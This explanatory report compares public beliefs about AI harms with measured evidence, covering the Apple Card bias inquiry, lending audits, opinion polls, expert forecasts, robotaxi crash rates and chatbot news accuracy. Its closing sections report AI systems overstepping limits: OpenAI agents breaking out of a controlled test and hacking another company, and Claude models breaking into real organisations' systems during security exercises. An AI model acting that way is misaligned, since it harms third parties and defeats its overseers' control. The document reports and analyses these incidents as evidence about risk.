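# When public belief about AI misbehaviour matters more than the misbehaviour itself

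## What does it mean for a belief to matter more than the facts?

Most accusations of wrongdoing against artificial intelligence (AI) systems and the people who use them concern interference, bias or danger. Interference means using AI to sway an election or a public debate, for instance with a fabricated video of a candidate. Bias means that a system treats one group worse than another, as when a lending model short-changes women or a chatbot's answers favour one political side. Danger covers systems that injure people, help others to injure them, or escape their operators' control. Some accusations turn out right, others turn out wrong, and many are never properly checked, but people act on them in the meantime.

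*Perceived misbehaviour* is what people believe an AI system, or someone using it, has done wrong. *Measured misbehaviour* is what audits, tests, incident records or official investigations show, with their margins of error. The *perception gap* is the difference between the two. It can run in either direction, since people may fear a harm that hardly exists or overlook a real one.

In an election, the perceived part might be the share of voters who think AI fakes changed the result. The measured part would be the number of fakes investigators found and, if anyone can estimate it, the number of votes those fakes moved. For a lender, the comparison is between what borrowers suspect and what auditors find in its loans. Danger is harder to measure because the harms people fear most have not happened, and the evidence consists of laboratory tests and records of smaller accidents. Measurements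 can also be wrong, through bad methods or missing data, so a perception gap is the difference between what people believe and the best available evidence, which may itself be inaccurate.

### The test and the Thomas theorem

A belief matters more than the facts for a given outcome if changing the belief, with the facts held fixed, would affect that outcome more than changing the facts, with the belief held fixed. The same belief may matter less for another outcome. For example, a rumour about a lender can do great damage to its reputation without changing the interest rate on an existing loan.

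The American sociologist W. I. Thomas, writing with Dorothy Swaine Thomas, stated the idea behind the test in *The Child in America* (1928): "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." Sociologists call this the Thomas theorem. Young's *Contributions of William Isaac Thomas to Sociology IV* explains that the line belongs to a discussion of case records and life stories. Someone with a delusion of persecution will write a very inaccurate life story, but the delusion still helps explain what that person does next. The theorem does not imply that the belief is true, and it allows for facts to have consequences whatever anyone believes.

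Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) illustrates the theorem with an invented bank. In 1932 the bank is sound, and much of its money is readily available. A rumour of insolvency spreads, depositors queue to withdraw their money, and within two days the bank is insolvent. The example comes close to a clean test because nothing in the bank's books changes before the queue forms. By contrast, Merton remarked, predictions about Halley's comet do not influence its orbit. He had in mind the hundreds of real banks that failed this way in the 1930s.

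The belief in Merton's story also made itself true, which is a special case. Calling a lender biased, for example, does not make it biased. In a footnote, Merton described the opposite possibility, a "suicidal prophecy", which is a forecast that fails to come true because it changes people's behaviour. Alarm about AI could work like this. If a warning about election fakes leads platforms to take them down, few fakes circulate, and the warning later looks exaggerated. Low measured harm is therefore weak evidence that the fear was groundless from the start.

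Beliefs about AI affect people's behaviour, their trust in institutions, and policy. The effect on behaviour is the most direct, as with the depositors who withdraw their savings. Trust suffers because someone who thinks a bank or an election office has cheated will discount what it announces next, including the true parts. Policy changes when regulators open inquiries, legislators draft bills, and companies rewrite their rules, sometimes before anyone has established what happened.

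### Four ways for belief and fact to meet

Public belief about harm can matter more than the facts even when the belief is correct. In September 2020 a PhD student, Colin Madland, noticed that Twitter's automatic photo-cropping seemed to favour his face over that of a Black colleague. Other users ran their own trials, posting tall images with Barack Obama at one end and Mitch McConnell at the other to see which face the crop kept. Researchers later confirmed the suspicion by measuring disparities by race and gender, and Twitter removed the algorithm in May 2021. Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), who describe the case in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, attribute the removal largely to the publicity.

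Public belief and the facts can also agree that there was no misbehaviour, which rarely makes news. Goldman Sachs, which issued Apple's credit card at its launch, for a time let applicants with limited credit histories offer their record of Apple purchases as extra evidence. The New York State Department of Financial Services found no violations in the scheme, though it sounds like a potential scandal. The complaints described in the department's *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) were about other things. Goldman dropped the scheme because the data did not improve its predictions.

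Belief can exceed fact, as it did outside Merton's bank on the first morning of the run.

And fact can exceed belief. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, obtained loan records from a large American online lending platform, including all the information its pricing model used. If a lender prices risk accurately, loans to different groups should earn about the same return. Across 79,251 three-year loans made in 2019, loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. The platform had charged women too much for the risk they posed. No borrower could have spotted this from her own offer, because the gap appears only when someone sets thousands of repayment histories beside the prices. The same audit found that Black borrowers got relatively cheap loans for their risk, the reverse of the usual worry about lending algorithms. (The platform had to infer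 sex and race from names and addresses, which may blur the size of these gaps.)

### The Apple Card

One system can fall under several of these headings, with a different answer for each charge against it. Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019. Goldman made the credit decisions with a statistical model, which let people apply on a phone and start spending within minutes.

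On 7 November David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of the programming tool Ruby on Rails, began tweeting about the Apple Card, which he called a "sexist program" (Wieczner and Morris, 2019). His credit limit was 20 times his wife's. Chatham House's *Is AI innately sexist?* (2020) reports that the couple filed joint tax returns and that she had the better credit score. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that his own limit was ten times his wife's. By 10 November Linda Lacewell, who ran New York's Department of Financial Services, had announced an inquiry. One of her reasons, according to MacRumors' *Regulators Looking Into Claims of Gender Discrimination in Apple Card Credit Decisions* (2019), was the "black box" problem, meaning that customers could not see how the decisions were made.

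The opacity was itself a complaint. In *About the Apple Card*, Jamie Heinemeier Hansson (2019) wrote that she had held credit in the United States for far longer than her husband, had never paid late and had no debts. The card's representatives told her "It's just the algorithm" and gave her no way to make her case. RAND's *Did No One Audit the Apple Card Algorithm?* (2019) treated this failure to explain as the more troubling part of the affair.

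The charge of sex bias was plausible on its face. Before the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of the 1970s, American lenders typically required a woman to bring a male co-signer. Goldman answered that it had never based decisions on gender, but this could not settle the matter, because American law recognises two forms of lending discrimination. One is disparate treatment, the deliberate use of a forbidden characteristic such as sex. The other is disparate impact, where a neutral-looking rule has unequal results that the lender cannot justify. As RAND pointed out, disparate impact does not depend on intent.

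The New York State Department of Financial Services looked for both. Its staff read several thousand pages of records, met the two companies, and interviewed applicants who had complained. Its statistical unit analysed underwriting data for nearly 400,000 New York applicants, covering the period from the launch to the first complaints. It used regression, which estimates how much an outcome differs between groups when other factors are equal. The Department also required Goldman to explain its decision on each person who had sent in a discrimination complaint.

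In March 2021 the Department reported that it had found neither form of discrimination. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and for each complainant Goldman could name lawful factors, such as income, debt or missed payments. Couples could receive unequal credit because lenders score individuals, and one spouse might be on the mortgage when the other was not, or hold several cards when the other held one. Many people believed instead that spouses who share their finances are entitled to equal credit. The Apple Card also did not allow authorised users, so spouses had to apply separately, which made the difference visible.

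The companies had already made several changes before the Department's report. Within days of the tweets, Goldman raised both women's limits to match their husbands' and scrapped a rule that made customers wait six months before appealing against their terms. An explanation of how the bank sets credit also appeared on the card's website. In June 2020, during talks with the Department, the companies introduced Path to Apple Card, a programme that shows rejected applicants how to qualify. By the time of the report, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had won approval. The accusation was of sex discrimination, but it led to a programme for rejected applicants of either sex.

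The Apple Card case comes close to a test of this, because public belief about Goldman's model changed overnight and nothing suggests that the model itself changed on 7 November 2019. Goldman made its first concessions within days, and Path to Apple Card came out of talks during the inquiry that the accusation prompted. The Department's finding of no discrimination came only after these changes, 16 months after the first tweet. There was no control group, though, and two famous husbands had spread the belief, so their fame may explain some of the response. Jamie Heinemeier Hansson came to that conclusion herself. She felt guilty about her raised limit and called the episode a story about rich people getting their way. The Department observed that those who first complained generally had no trouble getting credit elsewhere.

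Of the three routes, policy has the best evidence. Li and colleagues collected 17,984 tweets from four campaigns against algorithms, including those over the Apple Card and Twitter's cropping, and sorted them by function. Posts that spread the story or vented anger seemed more important for getting a response from companies and governments than posts that offered hypotheses or evidence. Because the study picked high-profile cases, it can't show how many equally angry campaigns got no response. The evidence on trust is the Department's judgement, as summarised by Banking Dive, that poor service and a perceived lack of transparency had undermined confidence in fair credit decisions. The Department based this on complaints and interviews, not a survey. It published no figures on whether women stopped applying for the card, so that remains unknown.

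The accusation persisted after the Department's finding. In 2023 Li and colleagues still introduced the Apple Card as one that "often gave men much higher credit limits than women" in married couples. That is strictly compatible with the finding, which compared people with similar credit records and did not measure how often husbands had higher credit scores than their wives. But a reader who knows only that sentence will probably think the card was biased.

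The finding is weaker than the headline "no discrimination" suggests, mainly for a technical reason. Suppose a bank sets each credit limit by a formula, L = f(X), where X is everything it knows about the applicant, which doesn't include sex. Two applicants with the same X get the same limit, so an analyst who compares women and men with the same X will find no difference, however badly f predicts women's repayments. Coots and colleagues make this objection to regression audits in general. They argue that an audit with the full set of risk variables correctly finds no effect of sex, while one with an incomplete set can err in either direction. The lender's model in their own study did not use sex and still charged women too much.

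To catch that kind of error, an auditor has to compare predictions with what borrowers later repaid. The Department described no such comparison. It also published no coefficients or margins of error, so outsiders cannot tell how small a disparity its analysis would have caught. None of this shows that the Apple Card was biased. Coots and colleagues studied personal loans at a different company and found a modest effect on women. A model that took account of race and sex would have raised women's approval rate by about 1.5 percentage points, though using one would be illegal. On sex bias, then, the public believed there was more misbehaviour than had been measured, but nobody can say precisely how much more.

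The inquiry also accepted credit records as they were. The Department acknowledged that credit scores reflect a long history of racial and gender discrimination, and that a lender can comply fully with the law and still perpetuate the effects of that history. Some of those who called the card sexist may have meant this, and if so, the report partly supports their claim.

Meanwhile cardholders were suffering a different harm from the alleged one, which had brought in a regulator within three days. In October 2024 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) ordered Goldman to pay $19.8 million in redress and a $45 million penalty, and Apple to pay a $25 million penalty, for misleading customers about interest-free instalments and mishandling disputed charges. Fortune (2024) reported that both companies had launched the card despite warnings from third parties that the dispute system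 was not ready. *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra* put the number of affected users in the hundreds of thousands and listed wrongful charges and damaged credit reports among the results.

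## What do people believe about AI, and where do experts differ?

New York's regulator concluded without a survey that the Apple Card affair had damaged public confidence. There are many surveys about AI in general, at least in the United States. Nearly all find more unease than enthusiasm, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the question asked.

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, published by Our World in Data, Roser (2026) compared surveys of Americans' views on AI. He included only surveys that used probability samples, in which the pollster picks people at random. Five surveys from 2026 qualified, and in all five negative views outnumbered positive ones.

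In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June, 52% were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% gave a middle answer. In a Quinnipiac University telephone poll of 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good, and 34% expected more good. Ipsos polled 2,545 adults for ABC News and the *Washington Post* from 9 to 13 October and found that 17% thought AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good". Gallup also surveyed 3,270 adults in May, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 in June and July.

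When Pew first asked its question in November 2021, concerned respondents outnumbered excited ones by about two to one. The ratio is now more than five to one. The 2021 question was worded slightly differently, opening with a short definition of AI and referring to "computer programs". That could account for some of the change, though probably not most of it. Party makes little difference, with 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans mainly concerned in June.

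### The autumn polls

Several more polls came out in September and October 2026, after news that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a controlled test and hacked another company. The most quoted result is from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. When asked "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", 38% of adults said they were very concerned and 35% said they were somewhat concerned.

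Roser takes the combined 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That is fair, but respondents did not say how likely they thought it was. The question asked about concern over something that "could potentially" happen, and someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand may still be somewhat concerned. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

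The autumn's news changed few minds about AI's overall effect. In September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good than harm, almost exactly as in March.

People's answers about the speed of AI development depend on the options a poll offers. Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (8 October 2026) reports a poll by the news agency and the research organisation NORC in which 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with only about half of Republicans, a much wider split than in Pew's survey. Quinnipiac offered four options. In its poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) also found a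 preference for slowing over stopping, although most people worried that AI would act on its own to harm humans.

### How the question shapes the answer

Offering a middle option changes poll results considerably. Negative answers outnumber positive ones by 21 points in Quinnipiac's poll, which has no middle option, and by 43 in Pew's, which has one. The gap is wider in Pew's because optimists were much more likely than pessimists to move to the middle. People who choose the middle may really hold mixed views. In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had an AI interviewer question tens of thousands of Claude users in 159 countries. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that hope and alarm mostly coexisted within the same person. One lawyer in Israel, for example, used AI to review contracts and feared losing the ability to read unaided. The respondents were users who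 accepted an invitation, so they don't represent the public, but their answers help explain why someone might choose a middle option.

Some people have no view. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) describes an online Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, ending on 20 September, in which 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society and 11% a positive one. The remaining half were unsure or did not answer, which the headline leaves out. The "new high" may also be due to chance. The negative share had risen 3 points from 36% in August, but each poll has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the margin on the difference between them is √(3² + 3²), or roughly 4 points.

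A larger sample reduces random error but not bias from who takes part. Opt-in panels consist of people who signed up to answer surveys, and Roser left them out because of this bias. He cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth; when Pew put the same question to its random panel, 3% agreed. Several of the most detailed AI surveys use opt-in panels. Anthropic (2026), announcing the first results of its Public Record series, reported on nearly 52,000 Americans. According to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*, the pollster YouGov questioned them online in November and December 2025. With 52,000 people, the random error is under half a percentage point, but differences between YouGov's volunteers and other Americans can still bias the results where weighting doesn't correct for them.

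Some poll questions lead people towards an answer by leaving out the drawbacks. In Quinnipiac's poll, 91% thought it important to establish "guardrails" for AI, a word few people would reject. The 86% who backed independent safety standards are better evidence, because that question mentioned that the standards might slow development. Reuters/Ipsos also made people choose, and 73% ranked safe and responsible development above keeping a lead over other countries, while 23% preferred keeping the lead.

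Questions about AI in general also average over very different uses. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found people more supportive where AI seems to add to human ability, as in medical diagnosis, and more sceptical where it replaces judgement or threatens civil liberties, as in surveillance. The review also criticises researchers for using perception, attitude, opinion, acceptance and trust almost interchangeably, even though someone may distrust a chatbot and still use it every day.

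### Concern and salience

*Salience* is how high an issue ranks among a person's concerns, as distinct from what they say when asked about it. Pollsters gauge it with open questions. Gallup (2026), for example, asks "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" without offering a list of answers.

In September 2026, 73% of Quinnipiac's respondents were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. But in both August and September, only 1% of Gallup's respondents named "Advancement of computers/technology", the category closest to AI in its *Most Important Problem* table.

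The ranking is very different when people are prompted with a list of fears. Chapman University in California asks Americans each year how much each item on a long list frightens them. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that in the 2026 results, AI "harming the political process" came third, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and AI hurting the economy came seventh. AI had never reached the top ten before. Chapman gathered its data in the spring, so the autumn's news cannot explain the ranking.

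Gallup's 1% probably understates worry about AI, because someone afraid of losing work to it may well answer "jobs" or "the economy" and be counted there. Even so, very few Americans name AI unprompted, and a politician looking only at the prompted polls would overestimate how many votes depend on it.

Job loss was the most common fear in Anthropic's survey, shared by 64% of respondents, followed by dependence on AI for thinking, at 56%. Fewer people worry about their own jobs. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports for Gallup that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. The two figures come from different questions and samples, but a gap of that size is consistent with Chapman's results, where harm to the economy as a whole ranked well above AI replacing people at work.

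People have hopes for AI as well as worries. In Anthropic's survey, 48% of people put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026), an Axios article, describes an October poll of more than 7,300 adults. Respondents expected AI to speed up economic growth without adding jobs, and overall sentiment was 42 on a scale from 0 to 100.

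### Outside the United States

Most of this evidence is American, and so is much of the research literature. Of the 251 studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, 28% covered the United States. Germany came next with under 10%, and only about a tenth of the studies compared countries. Findings about "the public" therefore mostly describe rich Western publics, and attitudes elsewhere could be quite different.

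Salience is easier to compare across countries. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) describes a Gallup study that surveyed about 1,000 people aged 15 and over in each of 107 countries between March and October 2025. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) reports that the economy, work, governance and safety were the most common answers when people named their country's biggest problem. Politics came first in the United States and only eight other countries. AI was not among the leading answers worldwide, so its low salience is not unique to the United States. The study did not measure what people in those countries think of AI, so those who did not name it may be hopeful, worried or indifferent about it.

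### Experts and the public

Comparisons with experts suggest that the public worries about AI even though it tends to underestimate, rather than exaggerate, what AI can do.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their answers from 20 April to 11 May.

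| Question | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the US over 20 years will be positive | 42.0% | 57.5% | 69.8% |
| AI will make people better at solving problems | 48.6% | 72.7% | 69.8% |
| AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 66.7% | 68.4% | 50.9% |
| Median year by which AI succeeds at 80% of eight-hour software tasks | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |

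The public expected slower progress than the experts did, but was still less happy about the prospect. Panellists also rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale where credit cards score 7 and electricity 8. Among those who took part in both rounds of the question, the experts averaged 8.06 and the public 7.25, somewhat above credit cards.

Experts disagree with one another a great deal. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the report on the panel's earlier rounds, attributed about half of the variation in expert forecasts to differences between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. Nearly all the forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting. In the 2026 round the median expert expected artificial general intelligence, which the institute defined as AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional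 in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost, by 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. (That forecast assumed that it arrives this century, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance.)

Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that the American public and the company's staff largely agreed about what AI could already do, but differed in what they expected by 2030. Among American adults, 39% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by then, compared with 91% of staff. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by the same date, compared with 5% of American workers. According to a summary on the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in panel between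 11 and 23 August, and 1,334 employees answered an internal poll at about the same time.

The public's 39% excludes adults who answered "don't know", as 12% to 21% did depending on the question. Counting them, only about 31% to 34% of those asked the Nobel question expected such a discovery by 2030. A repeat survey in September put the published figure at 44%, the biggest change in any answer. The staff had no "don't know" option, and they are hardly neutral judges, since they work with the newest models every day and chose to join the company that builds them.

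Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared older forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts somewhat less, and only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, though not by much. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected it to take until about 2054 for AI to solve a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions each with a million-dollar reward. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd's scoring covers only 18 months and relies heavily on benchmarks and company revenue, where change came fastest. He finds that most forecasters had rightly expected little effect on employment and economic output so far.

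The public has mostly underestimated what AI can do, and experts have too, though by less. This does not show that the public's fears are justified, because an AI system can be more capable than people think and still do less harm than they fear.

### Facts, forecasts and values

Very little of the disagreement is about present facts. The public and Anthropic's staff see today's abilities in much the same way. But Sacher and colleagues found that 26% of adults who use AI at work say it cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. Both groups may be right, since an engineer with the latest model may save more time than a clerk with an old chatbot.

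Most general opinion polls measure feelings or expectations about AI, so they provide little evidence about perceived misbehaviour. The Reuters/Ipsos question on AI's current effect on society comes closer to measuring it, but half of the sample had no answer. Beliefs about particular wrongs, such as election fakes or a chatbot's political slant, have to be measured with separate questions.

The widest measured gaps are in forecasts. Events will settle these disagreements as the forecast dates pass, and some are already settled. Differing forecasts also drive disagreements that seem unrelated to them. Among both workers and Anthropic staff, people who expect AI to do more of their own job also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong in both groups. The two groups seem to agree on how the labour market works but differ in their predictions about AI. If so, a worker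 who came to share the staff's view of AI's future abilities would probably become more worried about jobs.

People who agree about when AI advances will arrive may still disagree about values, which benchmark results can't settle. In the Associated Press poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to prioritize economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats were more likely to prioritize the environment. Trust in the industry involves both values and facts. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which may reflect the leaders' record or motives, or both.

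The answers about relationships are the hardest to classify as a disagreement over forecasts or over values. About two-thirds of both experts and the public expect AI to make people worse at forming relationships, yet the experts are much more likely to call AI's overall effect positive. They may expect larger gains elsewhere, or they may care less about the loss. To find out, a pollster would have to ask people how much harm to relationships they would accept in exchange for gains elsewhere.

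## How can we tell whether fear exceeds the risk?

Polls measure how worried people are, but we can't tell whether the worry is excessive without a separate estimate of the risk. Most evidence on AI misbehaviour comes from four sources: incident databases, which collect reports of things that went wrong; audits, which examine a particular system or its records; staged tests, which put a system in an artificial situation; and accident rates, which divide the harm by the amount of use. Any of the four can overstate or understate the harm.

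### Counting incidents

The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, a public archive that opened in 2020. Its editors include events in which someone alleges that an AI system caused harm or nearly did, mostly drawn from news reports. The archive held 233 incidents for 2024, 56% more than for 2023, according to Stanford University's annual AI Index. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs a similar monitor that collects incidents automatically from news articles.

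The archive holds roughly the harms that journalists report. A 56% rise in its count may mean that harms grew by 56%, or that harms stayed level while the share reported rose from 10% to 15.6%. Public alarm raises that share, because editors run more stories on subjects that worry their readers, so using the rising count to justify the alarm is partly circular. The count also doesn't adjust for how much people use AI. They used it far more in 2024 than in 2023, so harm per use could have fallen while incidents rose.

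The archive has an entry for the Apple Card, even though New York's regulator found no unlawful discrimination. The online lender that overcharged women, by contrast, did real harm that no borrower could have reported.

Compulsory reporting removes the dependence on news coverage but can include too much. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, and until June 2025 the rules covered almost any physical contact. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined 1,692 of these reports, from July 2021 to December 2024, for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and about a quarter of those were not crashes, did not happen on a public road, or happened while a person was driving. In one, a car scraped its underside while turning into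 a car park. The researchers judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 159 of the remaining 736 to the police.

### Robotaxis against human drivers

Self-driving taxis are the best case for comparing fear with risk, because at least one company's crashes and miles driven are on record. In a 2025 survey by AAA, the American motoring organisation, about six in ten US drivers said they were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle, and 13% said they would trust one.

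Waymo, Google's sister company, carries passengers in driverless cars in several American cities. The table gives crashes per million miles, excluding motorways. The human figures come from police records for the same areas.

| Measure | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes worth reporting to police, 2021–24 (Teoh and colleagues) | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Crashes with injuries, 2021–24 (Teoh and colleagues) | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
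| Crashes with injuries, to June 2026 (Waymo) | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Crashes with serious injury or death, to June 2026 (Waymo) | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The independent study is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Its 95% confidence interval for Waymo's crash rate is 25% to 40% of the human rate. Waymo's own figures, which it updates online, now cover 271.3 million miles.

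The first row counts only crashes that the researchers thought an ordinary driver would have reported to the police, a subjective judgement they made by reading the narrative in each federal crash report. Their dataset has 372 reports involving Waymo's driverless cars. Counting all of them would give about 7.4 crashes per million miles, far above the 4.06 for human drivers, but that comparison would be unfair because people don't report scratched bumpers to the police. By one official estimate, they fail to report over half of all their crashes. Of the crashes the researchers excluded, for all companies together, 16% had some police involvement on record. If that share held for Waymo's driverless cars and all of those crashes were added back, the rate would rise to about 2.3, still well below 4.06.

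Waymo's rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly above the human rate, but that figure comes from two crashes, and one fewer would have put it at about half the human rate.

The choice of comparison group matters more. Teoh and colleagues give a human injury rate of 1.49, and Waymo gives 3.77. For San Francisco alone, the rates are 1.27 and 6.71. Waymo scales its human figure up to allow for unreported injuries and weights it towards the streets where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous. Teoh and colleagues made neither adjustment and used the whole urban area. Waymo's adjustments are reasonable, and the overall percentage reduction is almost the same either way. In San Francisco, though, the reduction is about 76% on the institute's figures and 90% on the company's.

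Both sources compare Waymo with all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo says it uses this comparison because it shows how its cars change the safety of existing traffic. The company has also compared its software with a sober, attentive driver, but nobody can calculate the crash rate of such drivers without knowing how many miles they cover. Passengers can't compare the crash rates of robotaxis and ordinary taxis either, because there are no public crash and mileage data for taxi drivers. Teoh and colleagues accept the comparison with all drivers but say that doing better than the average driver does not by itself make a service safe. To match Waymo, a careful driver would need to crash about a third as often as the average one.

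The injury rates also make Waymo look slightly safer than it is, because 31 of its 64 cars had nobody inside when they crashed. The results apply only to Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says other companies do not release their mileage, so outsiders can't tell how often their vehicles crash. Cruise, a competitor that ended driverless service in October 2023, had 41 police-reportable crashes in driverless operation, over an unknown distance.

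AAA asked people about fear, not crash rates, and most of its respondents live where no robotaxi operates. Still, someone who avoids a Waymo in Phoenix because they think it crashes more often than the average driver is almost certainly wrong. That fear does exceed the risk, for Waymo in these cities and their mostly mild weather.

### AI answers to news questions

People may trust chatbots' answers about the news more than the answers deserve. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants* in October 2025. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions and graded more than 3,000 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context and separation of opinion from fact.

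In the study, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31%, and 20% had major accuracy errors, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. In a survey the BBC published alongside the study, just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they trusted AI to summarise the news accurately.

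These figures suggest too much trust among some people, but the case is weaker than the one for too much fear of robotaxis. Most British adults did not say they trusted the summaries. Those who did may have meant only that the summaries are usually right, which is a fair description of an assistant that makes no major errors in four out of five answers. The study had no human comparison group, so it can't show whether the assistants make more mistakes than the news articles people would otherwise read. The markers worked for organisations that compete with the assistants for an audience. The answers date from mid-2025, and newer models may do better or worse.

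A better measure of excess trust would be what people do with an answer. A wrong summary does little harm to a reader who trusts it but also opens the source. A reader who repeats summaries without checking them will pass on a major error about one time in five, if the 2025 rate still holds.

### Why a clean record proves little about rare disasters

Crashes and wrong answers happen often enough that we can count them. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, but that is weak evidence about how rare such an event is.

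If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. When none are seen, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance equals 5%, since any larger p would put it below 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

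If a company tests a model 10,000 times and sees no disaster, the 95% upper bound on the disaster rate is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion uses would produce 300,000 disasters, but the true number may be zero. The clean record therefore supports neither the people who expect catastrophe nor those who rule it out. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take about three billion clean trials.

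Data on robotaxis have the same limit. The human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' study were in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 0.022 per million miles. At that rate, 50 million miles would produce about one. Waymo had none over that distance, but by the rule of three its true rate could have been as high as 0.06 per million, nearly three times the human rate. Its record did not show that its cars had fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers. Waymo's data on serious injuries are much firmer, and imply 3 crashes with serious injury or death by June 2026, where human drivers would have had about 58.

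The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A billion conversations with a chatbot may all run on the same model, so a flaw that one person finds can show up everywhere within days. And we couldn't measure the frequency of a catastrophe that could happen only once.

### Near misses and tests

Investigators therefore look at smaller failures that might lead to large ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

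Anthropic first found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of exercises in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that search missed. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four cases and no others as severe. The rate was one case in 47,000 transcripts in the first search and one in 120 million in the wider one. The second rate is much lower mainly because the larger collection includes a lot of material unlike a security exercise. Neither rate measures how often such cases would occur in ordinary use.

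A separate incident produced a much higher rate. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the safeguards that protect the public versions switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, or 21% (margin of error roughly 11% to 35%), and its actions affected real people and organisations. The result shows that the model can do this, but it doesn't predict how often it would happen in everyday use.

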